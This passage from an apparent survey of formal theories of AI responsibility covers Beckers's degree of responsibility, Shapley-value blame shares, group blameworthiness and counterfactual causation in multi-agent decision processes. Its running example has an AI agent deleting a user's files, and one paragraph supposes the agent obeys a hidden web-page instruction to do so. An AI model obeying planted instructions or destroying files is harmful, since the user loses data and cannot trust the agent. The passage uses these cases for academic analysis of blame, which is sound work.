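The degree is 0 if the agent does not meet the conditions for responsibility. The number α weights the second term, and Beckers does not propose a value for it. The second assassin's degree for the explosion is 0.4 + α × 0 = 0.4. If all the members of the firing squad hit the prisoner at once and any one bullet would have killed him, each has a degree of 0 + α × 1 = α. The degree can be as high as 1 + α, so it is not a fraction of full responsibility.

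### Scoring the deleted files

By the agent's own probabilities, deleting the files raises the probability of loss from 0.05 to 0.1 and the probability that the agent causes the loss from 0 to 0.1. The agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 0.05 + 0.1α.

| What the agent believed or could do | Rise in probability of loss | Rise in probability of causing it | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 + 0.1α |
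| Certain that the purge job would run | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1α |
| Had checked and found no backup | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + α |
| Could also have copied the files first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1α |

In the second row, a pure probability test gives 0 because the agent thought the files were equally likely to be lost either way, but the agent is still responsible under the tie-breaking clause. In the last row, the cost of copying makes no difference because Beckers leaves costs to a later theory of blame. If there had been a backup, the owner would have lost nothing and the degree of responsibility would be 0 in every row, unlike the degree of blame.

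A weakness of the tie-breaking clause is that it applies only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose the agent is certain that the purge job would run, and that the owner could recover deleted files one time in a hundred but could never recover purged files. The probability of loss is then 0.099 if the agent deletes the files and 0.1 if it leaves them. Neither clause applies, so the agent's degree drops from about 0.1α to 0. A member of the firing squad would also have a degree of 0 if he believed that his replacement was a slightly better shot.

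The verdict can also depend on what triggers the backup process. In the example, the purge job responds to the files themselves. Suppose instead that the server starts the job only when the agent reports that it has left the files alone, and that the model has an extra variable for the agent's command erasing them. Deleting the files then leads to the loss through the command, and leaving them leads to it through the job. Neither path contains the other, so both choices pass the counterfactual NESS test. The agent's degree of responsibility falls to 0.05 + 0.05α. If the agent was certain that the job would run, deleting and leaving are equally likely to cause the loss, so neither clause applies and the agent is not responsible at all. Beckers added the second clause to prevent this kind of result. Software often has fallbacks that respond to what another component reports.

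### Typical and atypical actions

The degree depends on what each agent expected, so two agents who do the same thing can have different degrees. For example, two assassins shoot a victim at the same time, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. The reliable assassin had a 0.95 probability of shooting and the hesitant one had a 0.05 probability, and each knew the other's habits. The reliable assassin expected the victim to survive unless he fired, so his degree is 0.95 + α. The hesitant one expected the victim to die anyway, so his degree is 0.05 + α. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, the hesitant assassin would have the higher degree.

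Beckers finds support for this pattern in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* (2018), by the psychologists Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. In the study, 453 people watched a story about two drivers whose parked cars stopped a delivery truck from unloading. One driver parked there every day and the other only on the day the truck came. When either car was enough to block the truck, people gave the regular driver a mean rating of 6.66 out of 10 for causing the problem, and the occasional driver 6.16. When it took both cars, and a sign had warned the drivers about the truck, the occasional driver received 6.07 and the regular driver 4.86. Without the sign, the ratings did not differ significantly when it took both cars.

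A follow-up suggests that knowledge explains the difference better than rarity does. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2019) described two colleagues who cause a power failure by using two coffee machines at once. People agreed more strongly that the colleague who rarely used a machine had caused the failure (5.52 versus 4.54 on a seven-point scale). They also thought this colleague knew more about what the other would do. When the two worked on separate floors and had never met, the difference in causal ratings disappeared. *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (Kirfel and Lagnado, 2021) extended the finding in four experiments. People also inferred desire and intention more readily from an unusual action when the agent could better foresee its result.

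Beckers argues that Kirfel and Lagnado's explanation works well when both actions are necessary but runs into problems when either is enough, while his measure predicts the direction of the difference in both cases. The evidence for the second case is weaker, because the difference between 6.66 and 6.16 is small and, among people who saw the warning sign, fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment with 735 people, where the truck came on unpredictable days, the drivers' habits had no detectable effect. Beckers's measure still predicts a difference there, though a smaller one.

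The participants rated how much each person *caused* the outcome, not how responsible they were. In Beckers's theory, causation is all-or-nothing and doesn't depend on beliefs, and both drivers are causes. The ratings support his theory only if people used "caused" to mean something closer to "was responsible for".

Other experiments that did ask about responsibility raise a problem for any condition based only on the agent's beliefs. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* reports that people more often held an agent responsible for an unforeseen bad outcome if the agent could have looked for the missing information. Wanting to find out counted in the agent's favour, even if the agent never found out. Under Beckers's definition, an agent that was certain there was a backup has a degree of responsibility of 0, however easy it would have been to check. To account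 for this, one would have to replace the agent's actual beliefs with those it should have had, as with the degree of blame.

### Whether an AI system controls its actions

Most theories of moral responsibility also require the agent to control what it does. Beckers avoids the debate about free will by assuming that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program. This assumption is much weaker than that of Braham and van Hees, who take people to be planning agents able to reflect on their beliefs and desires and respond to reasons.

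The assumption suits a program with a precise specification. If a controller is supposed to close a valve at a certain pressure and a hardware fault makes it open the valve instead, the controller did not control that action. But a language model has no specification that gives the right action for every input. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to delete the files, and obeys it. Its neural network computed its output as its developers built it to, so on this assumption the agent controlled the deletion. The same is true if the software picks each action at random according to the model's probabilities and draws a command that had a one in a thousand chance. For such agents, the control condition excludes little besides crashes and faulty hardware.

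Philosophers who put more weight on control would object to more than these cases. *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025) defends the thesis that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion. Beckers's condition requires only a belief about alternatives. If the agent believed that copying the files would save them, it meets his belief condition even if the second disk had failed.

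Whether weak control is enough depends on the purpose of the verdict. It is enough for a developer who wants to find the faulty step in a run, because the developer can set the action variable to another value and solve the equations whether or not the agent was free to choose that value. It may even help that an action prompted by a hidden instruction still counts as a possible fault. Weak control is not enough to show that the agent deserves moral blame, and Beckers does not claim that it is. He treats responsibility as a precondition for blame and sets aside the question of who else should answer for what an AI system does.

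## Dividing responsibility among several agents

A failed run usually involves parties besides the agent, such as whoever scheduled the purge job and whoever neglected the backup in the file-deletion example. The measures described so far score each party separately, so the scores need not add up to a fixed total. In the 11–0 election, for instance, each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, and the sum is 11/6.

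That becomes a problem when there is a fixed amount to divide. A court dividing $100 of damages among eleven wrongdoers can't use these numbers, because it would collect $183. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, mention that Ferey and Dehez had already applied the Shapley value, which divides a fixed total into shares, to legal cases in which the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier. The results agreed well with some existing case law.

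### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It starts from a function v that gives a total for every possible group. The agents join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which its arrival changes v. An agent's share is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of joining:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

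The sum is over every group S that excludes agent i, and n is the number of agents. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To divide blame for an outcome, one can set v(S) to 1 if the members of S could together have prevented it and to 0 otherwise. If the agents join a group one at a time, each agent's share is the fraction of possible orders in which that agent's arrival raises v from 0 to 1. In the 11–0 election, it takes six voters to change the result, so the sixth to arrive raises v. Each voter is sixth in 1/11 of the orders and so has a share of 1/11. In the 6–5 election, the first of the winner's six supporters to arrive raises v, so each of them has a share of 1/6 and the other five voters have 0. The shares add up to 1 in both elections, but one can no longer tell from a share of 1/6 that the vote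 was decisive.

Four properties recommend the rule:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total for the whole group.
- Symmetry: agents that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that makes no difference to any group gets nothing.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent makes at least as much difference to every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

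Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. The theorem does not determine which function v to use, and most disagreement about blame concerns that choice.

### Two cars on a snowy junction

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) choose v to reflect what each agent could do. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they crash. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. They avoid the crash if at least one car stops.

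Neither car actually braked. For each group of cars, v is the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did and any other car does its best to prevent one.

| Cars held to "don't brake" | What the rest do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake, and crash only if both slide | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
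| Both | – | 1 |

If car 1 joins first, it raises the probability of a crash by 0.48, from 0.12 to 0.6, and car 2 then adds 0.4. If car 2 joins first, it adds 0.08 and car 1 then adds 0.8. Each car's share is the average of its two increases, which is (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64 for car 1 and (0.4 + 0.08)/2 = 0.24 for car 2. The shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because the probability of a crash was 0.12 even if both cars did everything they could to avoid it.

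Car 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes would have worked four times in five, compared with two in five for car 2's, so it gave up the better chance of avoiding the crash. If car 2 could always stop, the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Lowering car 2's share because it was less able to stop seems right if bad weather caught both drivers, but wrong if car 2 slides because its owner never replaced the worn tyres. The owner's neglect would then reduce car 2's share from 0.6 to 0.24. To account for the neglect, the modeller would have to include tyre maintenance among the actions.

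An agent can also use these shares before it acts. Mu and Najib subtract λ × share from each agent's payoff, where λ sets how much responsibility matters to it. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone. The formulas in their numerical example give both cars a share of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the 0.64 and 0.24, so a simpler case shows the idea better. Suppose that not braking is worth 1 to each car and that it cares about nothing else except its share. The shares, with car 1's first, are:

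| | Car 2 brakes | Car 2 doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 brakes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.08 |
| Car 1 doesn't brake | 0.48 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.24 |

When λ is below about 1.6, neither car brakes, since even a 0.64 share of the penalty is less than the 1 that car 1 gains by not braking. Between 1.6 and 12.5, only car 1 brakes, and the probability of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2. Above 12.5, car 2 brakes too, which lowers the probability to 0.12. As the penalty rises, the first car to brake is therefore the one whose braking most reduces the probability of a crash.

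### The blameworthiness of groups

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, every member of a group can have a degree of blameworthiness close to 0, even when the group causes harm. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice barely changes the probability that the fish die, and he gets almost no blame. All of them overfish, and the fish die. Judging the fishermen by what they should have believed doesn't increase their blame, because their predictions were correct.

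Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, for example by paying for sensors on the boats or lobbying for a limit on catches. For each attempt to coordinate, they calculate how much it would lower the probability of the outcome, then reduce that amount according to the attempt's cost, as in the definition for one agent. The group's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any feasible attempt gives. If no two fishermen speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group is hardly blameworthy. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

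The hundred fishermen's shares now add up to a non-negligible total, but each fisherman is still almost blameless. A group's degree of blame can't exceed 1, so if the fishermen are all alike, none has a share above 1/100.

A committee example shows how the shares depend on beliefs and costs. A bill needed four of seven votes, and five members voted no. One of them had believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She had also believed that n members could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost 2,000 more.

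| Member's situation | Group's degree | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group is less blameworthy in the third row than in the first, but she is more blameworthy, because her own vote matters more when pressure works less well. In the last row, she still has a small share because she could have put pressure on the others. Each row uses one member's beliefs, so the shares can be added only within a row. If seven members each have different beliefs, adding the shares they would calculate for themselves does not give a meaningful total.

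Some philosophers reject the idea that a group's responsibility is a total to be divided among its members. Cooper argued in 1968 that it may not break down into the members' individual responsibility, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. Friedenberg and Halpern note that he would probably reject efficiency, the axiom that the members' shares add up to the group's total. The argument for the Shapley value fails without that axiom.

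### Shares for the deleted files

In the file-deletion example, suppose the agent could have left the files alone, the scheduler could have cancelled the purge job, and the administrator could have made a backup, all at no cost. The administrator could have prevented the loss by acting alone, but the agent and the scheduler could have prevented it only by acting together. The middle column below shows each party's share of responsibility on the actual facts, and the last column shows each party's share of the group's blameworthiness according to the agent's beliefs before acting.

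| Party | Share on the facts | Share given the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1/6 | 0.033 |
| Scheduler | 1/6 | 0.008 |
| Administrator | 2/3 | 0.058 |
| Total | 1 | 0.1 |

Given these facts, the scheduler is as responsible as the agent, because v is a but-for test on groups and cannot detect preemption. Adding an alternative action changes the result more than any refinement of the formula. If the agent could also have copied the files first, it could have prevented the loss on its own, and the agent and the administrator would each have responsibility 1/2 and the scheduler 0.

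### Blame for average performance

A team of agents may do badly on average even when there is no single accident to explain. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares ways of dividing the blame for such a shortfall among agents that act together over many steps. It defines the shortfall as the expected reward of the best joint policy minus that of the team's actual policy.

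Performance monotonicity is a property meant to encourage good work. It requires that an agent's blame not rise if the agent switches to a policy under which the team does at least as well, while the other agents keep their policies. No method of dividing blame can satisfy this property together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property.

In a hypothetical case, one agent writes code and another is supposed to review it. The team earns 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. The reviewer skips the review and the code fails.

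- If no review could have fixed the bug, the reviewer made no difference, so the writer must bear the whole blame of 1.
- If a review would have fixed it, either agent could have prevented the failure alone, so each must bear 1/2.

Without a review, the team earns 0 with either bug. Performance monotonicity therefore requires the writer's blame to be the same in both cases, which contradicts the other three properties. The Shapley value satisfies those three but can assign less blame for worse work. If the unfixable code worked one time in ten, the writer's blame would be 0.9, compared with 0.5 for fixable code that never works.

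Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with several alternatives. "Marginal contribution" blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group the same weight. Their own method, "average participation", takes the improvement that each group could have made, splits it equally among the members able to make a difference, and averages over all groups. In one of their test environments, four agents earn a reward whenever at least m of them choose a certain action, and none of them ever does. With the shortfall scaled to 1, the definitions assign these totals:

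| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame when the remedy requires more than one agent. Under average participation, the total blame never exceeds the shortfall, and performance monotonicity holds as long as the same agents can still make a difference. That condition fails in the code-review case, where the writer's blame is 2/3 for the unfixable bug and 1/2 for the fixable one.

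Evaluators often have to estimate policies from records of the agents' actions. In simulations, using the best estimate typically blamed some agents too much. Triantafyllou and colleagues prefer to give each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. However, this approach assigns less total blame as uncertainty grows, and they conclude that no single method is best. None of these methods identifies the cause of a particular failure. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses that problem.

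### Gaps and diffusion

Under a yes-or-no standard of responsibility, a bad outcome may have no responsible agent, which is called a responsibility gap, or more than one, which is called diffusion of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold an agent responsible if it had an action that would have guaranteed a better outcome whatever the others then did.

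Suppose that fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it, and both do. Either factory could have saved the fish, so responsibility is diffused between them. Now suppose that a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support the petition, and both refuse. Neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so there is a responsibility gap. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each party in both cases, so it does not distinguish diffusion from a gap.

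Making people decide in turn, with each knowing the earlier choices, can close a responsibility gap. Suppose a dance team must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose red, white and blue without consulting one another, and the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, then Bob and Charles could each have matched Ann, so both are responsible and diffusion replaces the gap. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible, because she can always match one of the men.

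No order of decisions helps with the clemency petition, because whoever decides first can't guarantee clemency and whoever decides second can't overrule a refusal. Ordering the decisions also can't remove diffusion that already exists when everyone decides at once, because an action that guarantees a result whatever the others do still guarantees it when they take turns.

Checking a large system for these faults is hard. To rule out a gap, one must show that for every combination of choices, some agent had an action that would have succeeded against every later response. Jiang and Naumov prove that, for systems described by logical formulas, this problem is Π₃-complete, one level above the hardest causation problems described earlier. Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level lower, and so, surprisingly, is ruling out both faults at once.

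The standard ignores duties. In another of their examples, a driver brakes for a yellow light and a lorry that can't stop in time hits him from behind. Under the standard, only the driver who braked is responsible, because he could have avoided the collision by driving on. Designers should also probably not always remove diffusion, although Jiang and Naumov object that it lets people blame one another or wait for somebody else to act. If the file-deleting agent can copy the files, both it and the administrator can guarantee that the files survive, which is safer than if only the administrator can. Taking away the agent's ability to copy them would remove the diffusion but make a loss more likely.

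### Teams of humans and AI systems

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* criticizes the Shapley value and methods based on actual causation for putting most of the blame on whoever contributes most. It also objects to using real-world probabilities, and proposes judging an AI system by the standard of knowledge it should meet.

The proposal concerns systems in which an AI model decides cases when it is confident and passes uncertain ones to a human. An error is avoidable if the human would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. The AI and the designers of the rule for passing on cases share responsibility for avoidable errors. The human is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI passed the case on. If it didn't, the AI and the designers are responsible, even though the human would also have got the case wrong, because a responsible AI should always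 consider that a human might help.

In one test, a small neural network checked chest X-rays for pneumonia and could refer cases to a "doctor", simulated by a stronger network. The team made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the AI had referred only 2 of the 85. Under the rule, the AI and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including 83 that the "doctor" would have made too. No real doctor took part, so the results illustrate the rule but are weak evidence about hospitals.

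The demand for a proper standard of knowledge is reasonable, and it matches the lawyer's question about what a doctor should have known. It is less of an objection to the Shapley value, which can be applied to any function v, and Friedenberg and Halpern allow the probabilities to be those that society thinks an agent should have had. An agent that contributes more to the work also does not always get a larger share. At the snowy junction, both cars do the same thing, but their shares differ because of what they could have done instead.

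People seem to judge AI systems by how much they contributed. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late at the human's workplace. The human knew about closed roads and the AI knew about traffic jams. At some point, the AI asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided. Participants rated the human's and the AI's responsibility for the delay from 0 to 100.

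The journeys formed eight pairs. The car took the same route in both journeys of a pair, but the traffic differed, so the opposite decision about who should drive would have got the car there on time in only one of them. Participants rated the human 6.48 points more responsible when the other decision would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the experiment does not clearly establish an effect.

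Tsirtsis and colleagues predicted the ratings of the human by combining the chance that the other decision would have succeeded with how much one would have expected the human to make it. These predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the human drove. For the AI, driving time was the better predictor, correlating with the average ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.64 for a model based on what would have happened without the AI's help. Ratings of the AI varied little between journeys, and individual participants differed widely. Even for the human, driving time alone best predicted the ratings given by 21 of the 50 participants, while the combined model was best for only 3.

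## Causes in sequences of decisions

In most of the examples used to motivate these definitions, each party acts once. An AI agent may act dozens of times, and people and other programs respond to what it does, so changing one early action can change what everyone later knows and does. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, examines whether the but-for test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition still give sensible results in such settings.

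### Decision processes as causal models

The process in the paper's title is a standard model of several agents acting over time. The world has a state, which changes at each step with probabilities that depend on the agents' actions. The agents may not see the whole state. Each agent receives an observation and updates its information state, which contains everything it bases its decisions on. The agent's policy then gives the probability of each action.

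These probabilities describe what tends to happen, but not what would have happened in a particular run. To get counterfactuals, one rewrites every random step as a fixed equation with a noise variable:

- State = a function of the previous state, the previous actions and noise.
- Observation = a function of the state and noise.
- Information state = a function of the agent's previous information state, its last action, its new observation and noise.
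- Action = a function of the information state and noise.

The noise variables are independent and together form the context. Their values determine a single trajectory. To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at step 5, one keeps all the noise values, replaces that action and solves the equations again. At later steps, agents still follow their policies, so they may react to the change. A fresh simulation would also draw new noise, so a better result might be due to luck rather than the changed action.

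### Counterfactual eligibility

Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes each one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The victim survives only if both actions are set to "don't poison". The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore gives the strange result that the cause of death is poisoning the water at the first chance together with *not* poisoning it at the second.

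The paper's first requirement, counterfactual eligibility, excludes the second action from the cause. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state in the test world is the same as it actually was. In the test world, the assassin finds clean water at the second chance, so the information state is different. Leaving the water alone can therefore only be a contingency.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gets this case right because it can hold the second action at its actual value, but it violates the requirement in other cases. In one card game, it counted a player's third card as part of a cause. The player had chosen that card from a hand of 1, 2 and 3, but would have held 2, 3 and 4 in the counterfactual scenario used to test the cause.

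### Cause–witness minimality

In another example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice passes the but-for test, because the antidote would have neutralised poison in the water. The modified definition also counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim lives if one holds the poison in the wine fixed and moves the antidote there. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin would have switched to the water.

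The second requirement, cause–witness minimality, rules out any cause and contingency that together contain a smaller set that already works as a cause and contingency. The bodyguard's choice needs the assassin's choice as its contingency, but the assassin's choice is a cause by itself, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause. Adding normality to the Halpern–Pearl definition instead leaves the death with no cause. It excludes worlds where the poison and the antidote end up in the same drink, because such worlds are abnormal given what the assassin wants.

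### A definition that meets both requirements

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose a definition with three steps:

1. Find a set of actions that would prevent the outcome if one set them by hand, some of them perhaps to their actual values. The set must contain no action that one could leave out.
2. The actions in the set whose agents would have had the same information in the test world are the cause.
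3. The remaining actions in the set are the contingency.

This definition gives the right answer in both examples, but not in the older puzzle of an assassin who poisons the coffee only because a bodyguard has added an antidote. The definition still counts the bodyguard as a cause of the victim's survival, with the poisoning as the contingency. This story has the same structure as the one about the assassin with two chances, so the definition must treat them alike unless it is extended to include normality.

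The example of the deleted files also has this structure if the agent, the purge job and the administrator who made no backup all count as agents, and the job's schedule is part of the context. Saving the files without a backup requires setting the deletion to "no" and holding the purge job at "does nothing". The job would have found files in the test world but found none in reality, so its inaction is the contingency and the deletion is the cause. The missing backup is a cause on its own.

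However, contingencies can include only agents' actions. If the modeller treats the purge job as part of the environment, no contingency can hold it fixed, and the deletion no longer counts as a cause. Whether a scheduled script counts as an agent seems a poor basis for deciding whether somebody else's deletion caused the loss.

### Responsibility over many actions

The paper adapts Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to agents that act repeatedly. For each cause, the agent's score is m/k, where k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is its highest score across all causes.

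This rule assigns a lower degree of responsibility to an agent that would have persisted in wrongdoing. An assassin who would have poisoned the water only at the first chance has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because the second action adds to k. The proposed extension leaves an agent's own contingency actions out of k, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes and contingencies, so an agent that could have changed the outcome in many ways can score higher than one that could have changed it in only one.

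For the deleted files, the adapted rule gives the agent a score of 1/2 and the administrator a score of 1. Averaging over the two causes with equal weights lowers these scores to 1/4 and 1/2. The agent's score falls by half only because the model includes another party that could have prevented the loss.

### The card-game experiment

The researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to test how often the older definitions violate the two requirements. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. A prize card comes up in each round, everyone plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize's value. Two agents with simple fixed policies played two opponents who chose partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers analysed 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for causes of that result, considering only sets of up to four actions.

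One five-card game, in which every player always matched the prize, ended 0–0. Even this simple game had nine distinct causes under the new definition, and 19 combinations of a cause, alternative actions and a contingency. One cause was the first agent's opening card, a 5. Playing a 1 or a 2 instead would have turned the draw into a one-point win. Applying three of the paper's rules to its list of causes gives these degrees of responsibility:

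| Rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Chockler–Halpern | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average, counting each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average, counting all 19 combinations | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first agent could have won the game by changing one card, which is enough to decide its case under the adapted rule. The second agent had more ways to win, but each also depended on a later card. Changing the rule reverses the agents' ranking, although everyone agrees on the causes.

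With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. Most of these games had at least 13 causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. In most of them, two or more actions failed counterfactual eligibility and four or more causes failed minimality. Under the but-for test, which always satisfies minimality, three or more actions typically failed eligibility. Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the rule. The total can exceed 100% because it adds both agents' changes.

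Those percentages are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. For the adapted Chockler–Halpern rule, correcting minimality changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games. The experiment measures agreement with requirements that the researchers chose, and does not test whether people would agree with the corrected verdicts. It does show that the conflicts are common in an ordinary game and are not limited to hypothetical examples about assassins.

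### Why probabilities do not determine the counterfactual

The analysis assumes that the noise is known. In practice, even someone who knows every probability in the process exactly may be unable to say what would have happened, because different noise equations can produce the same probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible results, of which result 2 occurred:

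| Result | Probability after the actual action | Probability after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and each result occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the stretches are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, result 2 means that the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the alternative action, the same number would have given result 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have given result 4. If result 4 is a success and the others are failures, the actual action is a but-for cause of the failure under the second order but not the first. No experiment can tell the two orders apart, since both give the same probabilities for each action.

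Oberst and Sontag's solution is the Gumbel-max model, which the card-game experiment also uses. Each possible result's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The result with the highest score occurs. This reproduces any set of probabilities over a finite list of results. To evaluate a counterfactual, one samples draws consistent with what happened, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and checks which result now scores highest.

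The model has a property called counterfactual stability. The result can change to a different one only if the different result's probability rose by a larger factor than the probability of the result that occurred. In the example, result 3 became less likely while the probability of result 2, which occurred, stayed the same, so result 3 is ruled out. The counterfactual result is 2 with 77% probability and 4 with 23% probability.

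Stability can be wrong, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose an agent uploads a file to one of two servers, each of which fails half the time, and the upload fails. If the model records only success or failure, both choices have the same outcome probabilities, so a Gumbel-max model implies that the other server would certainly have failed too. That is correct if the whole network was down, but if the servers fail independently, the other one would have had a 50% chance of working. A separate variable for each server would fix the problem, but the modeller has to know to include one.

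### Effects that pass through other agents

An alternative action may look better only because someone else would have responded to it differently. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated hospital in which an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override them. Suppose the patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended a different treatment. That treatment may have been better, or so bad that the clinician would have overridden it.

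These possibilities can be separated by comparing three worlds. The first is the actual run. In the second, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everyone reacts to it. In the third, the AI does everything it actually did, but the clinician acts as in the second world. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the actual run.

The researchers selected alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly often, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. In these cases, the AI's recommendation would have been at fault under a simple counterfactual test, even though changing the clinician's behaviour alone would have achieved most of the improvement.

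These estimates assume that each variable's possible values have a known order and that increasing the noise never lowers the variable's value. This is the same model that uses stretches of a number line, so ordering the values 1, 2, 4, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 can change the estimates here too. In a separate test where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true order, using a wrong order could cause large errors.

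A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides an action's total effect into parts. At step 10 of one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. Overriding it with drugs that raise blood pressure would have given the treatment a 0.82 probability of success. Of this, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the change in the patient's condition. The method then uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI.

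The division could make blame more precise. A clinician should be able to foresee how a drug affects a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. If the AI's part is left out, the clinician gets 73.5% of the blame. The exact figure depends on the assumption about noise, which Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge is often false in practice, and they suggest using ranges of probabilities instead.

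### Conclusions that hold under every compatible model

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate such ranges for processes with one agent that sees the whole state. Without further assumptions, the ranges can be too wide to be useful. In a small example, the counterfactual probability of reaching one state could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gave 0.65, higher than the state's ordinary probability of 0.6, even though the state had been possible in the actual run and had not occurred. Lally and colleagues argue that failing to observe a possible result should not make it more likely in the counterfactual. Assuming this as well as stability narrows the range to exactly 0.6.

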